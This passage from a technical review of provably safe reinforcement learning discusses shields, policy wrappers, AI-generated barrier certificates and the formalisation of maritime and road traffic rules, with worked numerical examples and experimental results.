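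The table compares agents with no shield, with the adaptive shield, and with a shield whose bounds never improve. Neither type of shielded agent crashed.

| Simulated task | Return without shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed bounds | Average crashes in training without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
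| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with fixed worst-case bounds. In the bridge task, the robot could not learn to cross with fixed bounds because it never became certain where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. The shield checked actions quickly and never added more than 15% to training time.

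The method saves less work on the first system than on later ones. The specification for the train with unknown θ and φ has eleven sections, including the equations of motion, the invariant, the measurement noise and the rules for updating bounds. An expert has to write them all and prove the formulas that the framework generates from them. According to the paper, shields for realistic families of models usually need domain-specific insight. A railway company could then use the same proof for many trains and tracks, but a train that also had to slow down for curves would need a new safety condition and a new proof.

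Software could also do some of the expert's work. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch sketches a process in which an engineer writes an incomplete specification. It might list "brake fully" as an action without stating when braking is enough, or list a situation without an action for it. Synthesis tools or an analysis of the neural network fill in the gaps, and a theorem prover checks the result. Separate tools exist for parts of this process, but Mitsch describes combining them as future work.

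### A wrapper that fits any policy

The CALF-Wrapper in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) goes further and requires no model. It combines a trained policy with a fallback controller already known to bring the system to a goal and keep it there, though perhaps slowly. It also uses the policy's critic, a neural network that estimates how much reward the policy will earn from the current state. Many learning algorithms already train a critic.

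The wrapper stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's first estimate. At each step, if the critic's current estimate is higher than the reference by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, but the learned policy may still act with a probability that shrinks over time.

The guarantee depends on the learned policy getting only a finite number of turns. Suppose the critic's first estimate is −100, its output can never exceed 0, and ν is 1. The estimate can then beat the reference at most 100 times. If the probability of an extra turn starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 1% per step, the expected number of extra turns is at most 0.9/0.01, or 90. So, with probability one, the learned policy eventually stops acting. The fallback controls the system from then on and brings it to the goal, just as it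 would have alone. This argument holds even if the critic is badly wrong, as long as its output has an upper limit.

The wrapper takes little work to install and needs no retraining, equations of motion or optimisation at run time. But its guarantee covers only reaching the goal. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations, so a robot could hit a person and still satisfy the theorem by reaching its destination afterwards. The fallback must also be able to reach the goal from every state, including any the learned policy leads to. This is a strong assumption for a drone, which cannot continue to its goal after a crash.

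Like most safety layers, the wrapper works with any policy but must be adapted to each machine. Each new machine needs a fallback controller with its own proof, and the wrapper doesn't help produce one.

### Certificates and proofs written by AI

Writing proofs was one of the most laborious parts of verification, and AI has made it much easier. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the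 Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof that a car can stop in time is tiny by comparison, so a lack of people who can write proofs should matter less and less.

Someone must also find a suitable function for proving a controller safe, such as a barrier certificate. This is a function of the state that is at least zero wherever the system may start and negative wherever it is unsafe. It must also satisfy a condition which ensures that the system never moves from a starting state to an unsafe one. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, fine-tuned a language model to write such functions as formulas, so engineers don't have to choose a template and fit its parameters.

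*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for a similar approach that also checks its answers. A language model receives the equations of motion, the starting states, the unsafe states and the limits on the controls. It proposes a certificate and, where the system has controls, a simple formula for using them. A program first tests the proposal on sample states and rejects it if any of them violates a condition. Each condition then goes to an automated solver or to an AI agent that writes a proof in Lean. If the solver finds a counterexample or the agent gets stuck, the language model uses that information in its next proposal, up to a total of five proposals.

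They tested this on 105 systems, some of which required a proof of stability instead of safety. The program produced verified certificates for 81 of them within 40 minutes each. These included 66 of the 80 systems from earlier papers and 15 of the 25 that the researchers added, most of which have five or more state variables. At least one of five older methods could be applied to 51 of the systems. The program verified 40 of these, and the older methods together verified 19, some under relaxed conditions.

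Checking and feedback helped a good deal, as the program verified only 63 systems with a single proposal and no feedback. The Lean agent also depended on detailed error messages. For 26 conditions where its first proof had failed, it repaired one when told only that the proof was wrong, but 21 when given the type of error, its location and what remained to prove.

One example in the paper has two state variables and an unsafe disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The language model proposed formulas for the two controls and the certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂², which makes the unit circle the boundary the system must not cross. Solvers confirmed three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine and covered an unlimited range, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. The Lean agent proved it on the third attempt.

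A result like this gives engineers a set of states that the system can stay inside and a fallback controller that keeps it there, both of which a safety layer needs. A layer that acts at intervals would still need an extra margin.

The verified set may also be smaller than necessary, because Cao and colleagues check whatever set the language model proposes and do not try to enlarge it. In the example, the nearest unsafe point is about 1.83 from the origin, but the certificate covers only states within a distance of 1. A safety layer built on it would forbid the states in between, even if many of them are safe. The 81 certificates are good evidence that AI can find valid safe sets, but they do not show that those sets are large enough for a learning agent to do its job.

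The strength of the checking also varies. Automated solvers confirmed 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates, and Lean confirmed the other 43. Lean accepts a proof only if a small, heavily used core program can check it, while a solver's result depends on a much larger program being free of bugs. The risk is probably small, but a certifier might ask about it.

### What a proof checker cannot confirm

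A safety theorem for a car is about equations that are supposed to describe the car, so a correct proof does not by itself show that the car is safe. A proof checker can confirm that the theorem follows from the equations, but not that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², that the translation function rounds in the right direction, or that the listed unsafe states are the ones people care about. In LLM2Cert, the equations and the unsafe states are inputs that the language model may not change.

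AI can also write equations and PRISM models, but a proof checker cannot verify that a model matches the real system. If an AI system assumed dry roads when it modelled the braking car, every proof about that model could pass while the real car hit obstacles in the rain. Writing models faster could make this problem worse if engineers examined each model less closely than one they had written themselves.

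A prominent proposal for AI safety faces the same problem on a larger scale. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that powerful AI systems should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These correspond closely to the parts of a safety layer. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the idea. Progress on AI-written proofs helps mainly with the verifier. A world model for a power grid or a hospital would still have to include everything that matters for safety there, which is much harder than describing a car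 on a straight road.

Engineers can at least watch for signs that a model is wrong. Mitsch describes ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified model into a monitor for the running system. The monitor checks whether the system's behaviour fits the model and switches to a fallback when it doesn't. Its formulas take little computation to evaluate, and a proof links them to the original safety theorem, so engineers don't have to work out for themselves which signs to watch for.

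On the wet road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, the monitor would detect the problem after the first half second of full braking. The model predicts a speed of 7.5 m/s by then, but the car is still moving at 8.5 m/s. If the car began braking 30 m from the obstacle, it now has about 25 m left and needs only 12 m to stop. If it began at 16 m, it has 11.4 m left, so the warning comes too late. The monitor cannot detect weaker braking while the car holds its speed, because the wet-road and dry-road models then predict the same motion. An occasional brake test at a safe distance would reveal the difference, but someone has to think of including it.

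The remaining labour is therefore increasingly physical. An AI system may be able to write and prove a new braking model in minutes, but if engineers want to test it against 300 recorded emergency stops, someone still has to drive the car and brake 300 times, on wet and dry roads.

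## What simple safety specifications leave out

A safety layer with an accurate model and a correct proof can still allow harm, because the proof rules out only what the specification forbids. Krasowski and colleagues found that most specifications in the research literature require only stabilisation (staying near a set point) or reach-avoid behaviour (reaching a target while staying out of a forbidden set).

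### Why most proofs are about sets of states

Specifying safety as a set of states suits the methods that compute safe actions, including the backward search on a finite model, barrier functions and set-based reachability. It also suits predictive filters, which solve a small reach-avoid problem at every decision. In each case, a program can check a state without a record of how the system reached it. For the braking car, a gap of 11 m at 10 m/s is safe whatever the car did before.

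The theory allows more complex specifications. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reach-avoid requirements are a special case of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Krasowski and colleagues define safety to include moving forbidden regions and temporal logic, and they describe a 2018 shield that started from temporal logic formulas. But of the 21 general-purpose methods they compare, counting their own, only three start from such formulas. One reason they give is that complex guarantees usually take more computation.

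Newer work mostly follows the same pattern. Yun and colleagues kept a vehicle in its lane and a drone below a ceiling. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) presents a method that accepts any temporal rule, which the paper says goes beyond most work on safe reinforcement learning. It then evaluates the method on two kinds of rule:

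- G(¬bomb), which means "never enter a cell with a bomb";
- G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal), which adds "and eventually reach the goal".

The paper mentions harder rules, such as visiting coloured cells in a given order, only as a possibility.

### A car that never moves

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the specification "do not hit the obstacle." The reward normally encourages the agent to drive, so this does little harm as long as the safety layer allows enough actions. But the guarantee does not cover whether the car drives anywhere, so the proof remains valid even if an over-cautious layer verifies only braking as safe.

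Standing still can also be dangerous. Suppose the car approaches a level crossing at 10 m/s, and the layer starts full braking when the front bumper is 6 m from the tracks. The car needs 10 m to stop, so it stops with its front 4 m onto the crossing. Engineers can forbid this, because "stationary on the crossing" is a set of states. But braking would then not be a valid fallback everywhere, and they would have to prove that the car can always either stop before the crossing or clear it.

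A requirement to reach the destination is a liveness property, which means that something must happen eventually. No finite recording can prove that a car has violated it, because a car that has stood still for a year could still set off tomorrow. Every violation of a safety property, by contrast, shows up within a finite time, as when a recording of a crash proves that the car broke a rule against crashing. A safety layer blocks actions that would make a violation unavoidable, and a car that is merely waiting never takes such an action.

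A deadline makes progress a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. But a hard guarantee must hold even under the worst conditions the model allows. If the model allowed a road to stay blocked for 40 minutes, the safety layer could not verify any action at the start of a car journey with a 30-minute deadline.

Könighofer and colleagues also suggest a shield that only prevents the agent from making its goal unreachable. If a drone has 20 minutes of charge and is 12 minutes from its destination, the shield could let it circle for eight minutes, but would then permit only moves that get it there before the battery runs out. A parked car has no such deadline, so guaranteeing that it arrives would require a further assumption, for instance that the agent sometimes picks actions at random and so eventually tries the ones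 that lead to the goal. Many agents do this during training, but engineers usually switch random exploration off afterwards.

Other methods of guaranteeing progress don't rely only on blocking actions. Mandal and colleagues verified a finished docking policy, and the wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues eventually switches control to a fallback.

Reach-avoid specifications also leave out the cost of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* criticises existing formal methods for focusing on whether a system satisfies its specification and neglecting the cost of doing so. A drone that reaches its goal by a long detour satisfies a reach-avoid specification just as well as one that flies straight there.

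### Waiting at a red light

A set of positions and speeds cannot express the rule that a car must wait at a red light, then move off safely but quickly at green. Krasowski and colleagues find this rule missing from current work. A car in the middle of a junction while its light is red may have entered legally on green or run the light, and its position, its speed and the colour of the light could be the same in both cases.

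The specification therefore needs memory. Könighofer and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to convert the rule into an automaton, a small machine that records which stage of the rule the system has reached. Engineers combine this automaton with the model, so the stage becomes part of the state. "Entered on red" is then an ordinary forbidden state, and the usual algorithms apply again.

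A richer specification requires a larger model. With 100 steps each for position and speed, the car has 10,000 grid cells. Tracking three light colours and whether the car entered legally multiplies this by six. A clock that counts up to 60 seconds in half-second steps multiplies it by another 120, bringing the total to 7.2 million cells. A model of that size is manageable for a car on a straight road, but the same factor of 720 would raise the memory for a six-variable drone from 1 TB to 720 TB.

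The rule also depends on how traffic lights work. If a light could turn red without warning, a safety layer that assumes the worst case would never let the car through on green, because every crossing includes a moment when the car is too close to stop.

A guaranteed yellow phase solves this problem if it is long enough. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the light turns yellow just after a decision. The car may continue for half a second before braking, so it needs up to 15 m to stop. If yellow lasts three seconds, the car can cover 30 m before the light turns red, so it can always either stop or cross the line in time. If yellow lasts one second, the car can cover only 10 m, so between 10 and 15 m from the line it might be unable to do either. The layer would then have to slow the car to 5 m/s before the junction, because at that speed the car can stop within 5 m and can also cover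 5 m before the light turns red.

"Quickly" needs a definition too. Engineers might require the car to move within two seconds of a green light, but a pedestrian may still be crossing. They then have to add that the junction must be clear, and define "clear". People who formalise traffic rules face many such choices.

### Collisions that other people cause

A rule that forbids all collisions makes the car responsible even for those that other people cause. If a pedestrian could step out from a row of parked vans 5 m ahead, and the car takes half a second to start braking, it can stop in time only if it is driving at 5 m/s (18 km/h) or less. At a distance of 1 m, the limit falls to about 1.5 m/s, which is walking pace. Even parking does not guarantee safety, because another driver can run into a stationary car.

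This is why designers often settle for passive or legal safety. In robotics, passive safety usually means the robot has already stopped if a collision happens. In driving, legal safety means the car must not cause an accident, and the safety layer may assume that other road users also follow certain rules. Krasowski and colleagues point to existing proofs of such safety for automated driving and mobile robots.

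If the layer assumes that nobody will step out from between the vans, the car may pass them at 10 m/s. If a child then runs out 5 m ahead, the car will hit the child at about 7 m/s even if it brakes immediately, and this does not violate the weaker specification.

Some weakening of the specification is hard to avoid, but it makes the guarantee depend on a judgement about how other people will behave. Assuming that pedestrians stay on the pavement may be reasonable on a main road, but it is dangerous outside a primary school when classes end.

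### A limit on total risk

Specifications that tolerate some risk also have to make clear whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole run. In Könighofer and colleagues' four-step toy problem, where each risky action fails one time in ten, a shield that judged each step separately let the total risk reach 34% despite a limit of 10%. Such a shield ignores risks that the agent has already survived. Over the whole run, even two risky actions exceed the limit, with a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

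Könighofer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The shield could track the agent's past actions and permit the risky action only once. This keeps the total risk at 10%, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, because they count past risks even when nothing went wrong. Alternatively, the shield could block the risky action altogether. That works in the toy problem, but in general it can block every action even though safe policies exist.

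*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit between zero and one, there are environments in which no shield can keep the total risk within the limit without interfering with any acceptable policy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model made of states, actions and probabilities.) If the limit is zero, an ordinary shield can do this.

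In their counterexample, the agent reaches a left or a right state with equal probability. In each state, it can choose a safe action or one that certainly leads to disaster, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the states is acceptable, but one that chooses it in both always fails. In any one run, however, the shield observes only one of the two states. If it permits the disastrous action in both, the total risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the action on the left, it interferes with an acceptable policy that would have chosen the safe action on the right.

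The shield therefore has to assume something about what the agent would have done in the state it did not reach. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour there. It keeps a running total, adding at each step

(probability of reaching this point) × (extra risk compared with the safest choice).

In the four-step problem, the first risky action adds 0.1 and uses up the whole limit. A second would add 0.09, so the shield blocks it. But in the left-right problem, the fatal action adds only 0.5 in either state, and the optimistic shield permits it in both. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour in the other state and blocks the fatal action in both. It always stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no risk.

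Heck and colleagues get better results by building a shield from a log of the agent's choices:

1. The program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. It takes a choice from the log, together with the history that led to it, and calculates the highest total risk that any policy could run if the shield permitted this choice too.
3. It adds the choice if this risk is within the limit, discards it otherwise, and moves on to the next one.

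Every shield produced this way respects the limit. With more data, the shields approach one that cannot permit any more policies without becoming unsafe. However, the shield also depends on the order of the log. In the left-right problem, the program permits whichever fatal action it finds first and blocks the other, although the specification gives no reason to prefer either.

The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it must add new choices only after a run ends. If it added them immediately, it would allow the fatal action in whichever state the agent had reached, and an agent that always chose that action would be certain to fail on its first run.

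Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four small simulated tasks. The table shows some results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. The step-by-step shield is an older type that limits the risk each action may add.

| Task | Limit on total risk | Risk without shield | Risk with step-by-step shield (choices permitted) | Risk with shield built from log (choices permitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
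| Slippery corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Drone delivery, small grid | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The step-by-step shield often either blocked all risk or changed nothing. In the power management task, it changed nothing even when the limit was 1%. On the large grid, it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the new shield, but without a proof, a designer could not have relied on that result.

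The new shields were also practical to run, handling at least 700 checks per second and adding less than 500 MB of memory on models with up to 87,000 states. But they require a complete model with correct probabilities, which takes a lot of work to obtain for a real machine.

### Choosing the threshold

Even if a shield enforces a limit correctly, someone still has to choose the limit. In Könighofer and colleagues' simulation of a delivery drone in gusty wind, the drone's route depended on the shield's risk threshold. The drone flew between the buildings with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, and all the way around them with a threshold of zero. Without a shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, and lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. But the drone learned faster and earned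 higher reward with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

This is a good argument for tolerating some risk in a simulation, but the thresholds are far too high for a real delivery service. A drone with a 3% risk of crashing on each flight would crash about 30 times in 1,000 deliveries. The risk over a whole flight could also exceed the threshold, because these shields judge each step separately. A realistic limit might be one crash in a million flights. A limit that strict would probably also send the drone the long way round, because two badly timed gusts in a row have a probability of 0.25% if each gust has a probability of 5%, as in the simulation.

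### Harm without a collision

Some dangerous behaviour involves no collision. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were trying to block traffic, according to ABC News in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

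These incidents show how little a collision-only specification covers. By Waymo's account, they would not have violated such a specification, but the regulator considered the danger serious enough to stop the service. Waymo also reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the regulator did not consider that sufficient. Neither article says Waymo uses provably safe reinforcement learning, so the incidents are not evidence against that method.

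A closure matters because people work in the road expecting traffic to stay out. If a worker stepped into the lane 30 m ahead of a car driving at 25 m/s, the car would hit the worker at about 18 m/s even if it immediately braked at 5 m/s². Legal safety might not prevent this either, because the safety layer may be designed on the assumption that nobody walks on a freeway, which is false where people are working.

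A construction closure is a region, so engineers could treat it as an ordinary forbidden set, but the layer would need to know where closures are as they come and go. Waymo had already filed a recall after 13 incidents in April and May, as Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, from Roads & Bridges, reports that the cars in those incidents drove past ramp closure signs and into active work zones. Waymo gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, and its cars entered work zones again. A specification that included closures would have counted these incidents as violations, but it would not have prevented them if the cars failed to recognise the closures.

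The Highway Patrol incident would be harder to turn into a rule. A patrol car in a given position may be driving normally or holding back the traffic behind it, depending on how it has been moving and what its driver intends. Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Most people would understand that requirement, but it is far from a formal specification.

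Other harms arise only from many trips combined. If a thousand driverless taxis used the same residential street to avoid a queue, the people living there would suffer even though no car had entered a forbidden state. A safety layer that checks each car separately could not detect this.

### The case for simple specifications

Simple specifications are easier to check. An engineer can read "the gap must be at least v²/(2B)", work out by hand that this means 10 m at 10 m/s, and test it on a track. A junction rule with exceptions for pedestrians, police officers and broken lights is much easier to get wrong, and a safety layer will strictly enforce the rule even if it is wrong.

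Each added rule also forbids some actions, and two sensible rules can together forbid every available action. Suppose engineers limit a shuttle bus to braking at 2 m/s² so that standing passengers do not fall. Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 25 m. If an obstacle appears 16 m ahead, the bus must either exceed the braking limit or hit the obstacle. The engineers would have to rank the two rules and prove that the safety layer follows the ranking.

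Preventing the worst outcome is also valuable in itself. If its model is accurate, a layer that rules out collisions prevents irreversible harm, while the reward can encourage progress and comfort. Könighofer and colleagues see this separation as a strength of shielding because the safety specification does not depend on what the agent is learning.

This division of labour works well for harms that people can tolerate occasionally, such as a late arrival, but less well for entering a construction closure. An agent that only loses some reward for entering one may still do so when the detour is long enough, and the people working there depend on it never doing so.

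## Writing and checking realistic specifications

Many of the rules a safety layer might enforce already exist in law, but lawmakers wrote them for people. Someone has to turn the legal sentences into formulas and the vague terms into numbers. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) calls such work "often tedious" and does it for ships. The thesis reprints several papers written with Matthias Althoff, including two on the COLREGS, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

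### A collision rule for ships

When two motor ships are on crossing courses and might collide, the one that has the other on its right must give way by turning clearly to the right. The other must hold its course. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, write the duty to give way in temporal logic. With simplified names and their time limits in seconds, it reads

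G( lasting_crossing ⟹ F[0,130] right_turn ∧ F[60,200] ¬collision_possible ).

G means "at every moment", and F[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b seconds from now". So whenever a lasting crossing encounter begins, the ship must complete a clear right turn within 130 seconds. It must also be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter begins.

Each name in the formula stands for a predicate, a test that returns true or false for given positions, headings and speeds. Defining each predicate requires specific numbers.

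| Idea in the rule | What the predicate tests | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | Whether the ships would pass too close if both held course and speed | Within 420 s, and closer than about two lengths of the other ship |
| On the right | Direction of the other ship, measured from the bow | 5° to 112.5° to the right |
| Crossing | Whether the other ship is heading to the left | At least 5° away from the same or the opposite course |
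| Lasting encounter | Whether the encounter would persist if nobody reacted | 60 s |
| Clear turn | Change of heading | At least 20° |

The 112.5° follows from an angle in the COLREGS, but the COLREGS do not define how far to the side a ship can be and still count as ahead. Researchers usually set this limit to 5° or 10°. Most of the other numbers are also the researchers' own interpretation.

These numbers determine what the ship does. If two ships travel at 15 knots on courses at right angles, the 420-second limit makes the rule apply from about 4.5 km away. A 300-second limit would reduce this to 3.3 km. According to Krasowski's thesis, the longer limit may be too cautious near the coast.

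The definitions also leave a gap. Suppose two ships travel at the same speed towards a collision, and the first sees the second 4° to the right of its bow. Their courses are then 8° from opposite. The head-on rule does not apply because it requires courses within 5° of opposite, and the crossing rule does not apply because it requires the other ship to be at least 5° to the right. Neither ship has to do anything until a separate emergency rule takes effect. Krasowski and Althoff prove that no two of the encounter rules apply at once, but this does not ensure that one applies whenever ships are on a collision course. Using 10° instead of 5° would only move the gap to larger angles.

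### Enforcing the rule at sea

The safety layer keeps track of encounters with a chart of six states: no encounter, holding course, three kinds of giving way (crossing, head-on and overtaking), and emergency. In a crossing encounter, it works as follows:

1. It simulates right turns of at least 20° within 40 seconds. If necessary, it extends them in further segments of 40 seconds, up to a total of 200 seconds.
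2. It accepts a manoeuvre if the ships keep a safety margin throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end.
3. It lets the agent choose only among the accepted manoeuvres, which is a form of action masking.
4. It hands control to an emergency controller if the other ship could reach the agent's predicted path within 180 seconds.

In the simulated manoeuvres, the other ship holds its course, as the rule requires. The emergency check instead covers every movement the other ship could make within assumed limits on its speed and acceleration.

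Krasowski and Althoff trained ten agents of each type on 1,400 artificial encounters and tested them on 600 others. They also used 49 close encounters from a month of recorded ship traffic off the US coast.

| Agent | Goals reached | Collisions | Rule violations per trip | Goals reached in recorded encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule reward, no layer | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% |
| Rule reward, no layer | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% |
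| No rule reward, layer added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% |
| Rule reward, layer added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% |
| Rule reward, trained with layer | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% |

Agents trained with the layer reached their goals about four percentage points less often than an agent without the layer that was rewarded for following the rules. Their trips also took longer, averaging 647 seconds instead of 544. Adding the layer only after training roughly halved the success rate, probably because it led the agents into situations they had rarely seen. In the recorded encounters, which were less critical, the three types of agent with a layer had no statistically significant difference in goals reached.

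The proof shows that the ship follows the formal rules, but not that it avoids collisions. The COLREGS do not say exactly how a ship should minimise risk in an emergency, so Krasowski and Althoff had no specification to verify the emergency controller against. They therefore relied on tests, which gave a good result of no collisions in 6,000 artificial encounters. The proof also assumes open sea, exactly two ships, and perfect measurements of the other ship's position and movement.

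### Motorway rules that most drivers break

Road rules need the same treatment. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised rules for German motorways in four steps. They collected legal texts, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and rewrote each rule in precise everyday language that a lawyer could check. They then defined the predicates and combined them into formulas. Their rule on following distance is, in simplified form,

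G( same_lane ∧ other_car_ahead ∧ ¬recent_cut_in ⟹ safe_distance ).

The cut-in condition gives a driver three seconds to restore the distance after another car moves into the gap. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) also puts exceptions on the left of the implication arrow, where they limit when a rule applies.

The safe distance is

v²/(2B) − v_L²/(2B_L) + v·t,

where v and B are the following car's speed and braking power, v_L and B_L are those of the car ahead, and t is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set B to 10 m/s², B_L to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 s. When both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is only about 11 m. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a person, it would be 32 m.

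The rules were tested on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, with each recording lasting several seconds. Only 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, even when it was calculated for a reaction time that few people could match. The speed rule was obeyed by 78%, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Every vehicle obeyed three of the rules, but only because none stopped, turned round or needed to make way for emergency vehicles, so the recordings provide little evidence about whether those formulas are right.

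Ships did much better. Krasowski's thesis reports that, on average, 98% of about 1,300 ships in recorded traffic obeyed all the formalised rules. Ships on the open sea have plenty of room, and a ship that has no encounters automatically obeys the rules about them.

A low score can mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. For instance, a truck driving at 85 km/h violates the speed rule because the limit for trucks in the test was 80 km/h. The rule probably matches the law, but a vehicle that follows such rules strictly will drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that this need not disrupt traffic, because automated vehicles react faster than people.

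Following distance and speed are also among the easier things to regulate. In a later paper on junctions, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite statistics that attribute 16.1% of accidents to insufficient distance and 10.8% to inappropriate speed. They argue that preventing such accidents is fairly simple compared with following the many rules that apply at junctions.

### Rules that need memory

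In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton that a safety layer uses to track past events grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

Suppose a ship had to sound its horn exactly 130 seconds after every moment another ship was within 1 km. With time steps of 10 seconds, the automaton would have to store whether another ship had been that close at each of the last 13 steps. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations. Each extra step of delay would double this number but make the formula only slightly longer.

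If the ship only had to sound its horn at some point within the 130 seconds, one signal would fulfil every outstanding duty. The automaton could then track only the oldest duty, which takes 14 states. The maritime turning rule has this simpler form. Small differences in wording can therefore greatly change the amount of computation required, and the person writing the rule may not notice.

Krasowski and Althoff avoided a large automaton by designing their six-state chart by hand and proving that it follows the rules. This saves computation but takes expert work, and other rules would need a new chart and a new proof.

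Another way to handle complicated rules is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. A 2023 paper reprinted in Krasowski's thesis does this for a small robot that must avoid a moving obstacle by turning in a prescribed direction. The method runs N random simulated trials of a controller and checks the formula in each. If every trial satisfies the formula, then with confidence

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

the controller satisfies it in at least a share 1 − ε of all such trials. For 99% confidence that at least 99% of trials would succeed, 459 successful trials are enough. The learning agent may then adjust the controller's commands within a limited range, and has to pass the same test after training. The method needs only a simulator, not equations of motion, and the researchers also ran the trained agent on real robots. But a 1% failure rate would be far too high for a ship or a car, and a stricter limit needs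 many more trials.

### Rules that conflict

Adding rules makes conflicts between them more likely. Suppose one ship is overtaking another while a third approaches the overtaken ship from its right. The overtaken ship must hold its course because of the first ship but turn to avoid the third. The COLREGS have no rule for resolving such conflicts, so Krasowski and Althoff consider only two ships. They suggest that regulators extend the rules.

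Even with two ships, the rules need an order of priority. The emergency rule comes first, then the duties to give way, then the duty to hold course. If one ship is holding its course and the other turns so that the first must now give way, this new duty overrides its duty to hold course.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes planners that relax lower-priority rules when they cannot satisfy them all. A car can then cross a solid line to pass a broken-down truck instead of getting stuck behind it. But this weakens the guarantee for each rule, because the car is only guaranteed to follow it unless a more important rule prevents that. Someone also has to rank the rules, and a mistake in the ranking could be as harmful as a mistake in a formula.

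Engineers can look for conflicts between traffic rules before a car is on the road. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes writing each rule as a timed automaton (an automaton with clocks) and running the automata together to find rules that may conflict.

### Rules that cannot be satisfied

A specification can also leave the agent with no permitted action even if no two of its rules contradict each other. A specification is satisfiable if at least one sequence of events and actions obeys it. A safety layer needs a specification that is also realisable, meaning that the agent can obey it whatever the environment does. A 30-minute deadline for a car journey is satisfiable, but it is not realisable if a road may stay blocked for 40 minutes.

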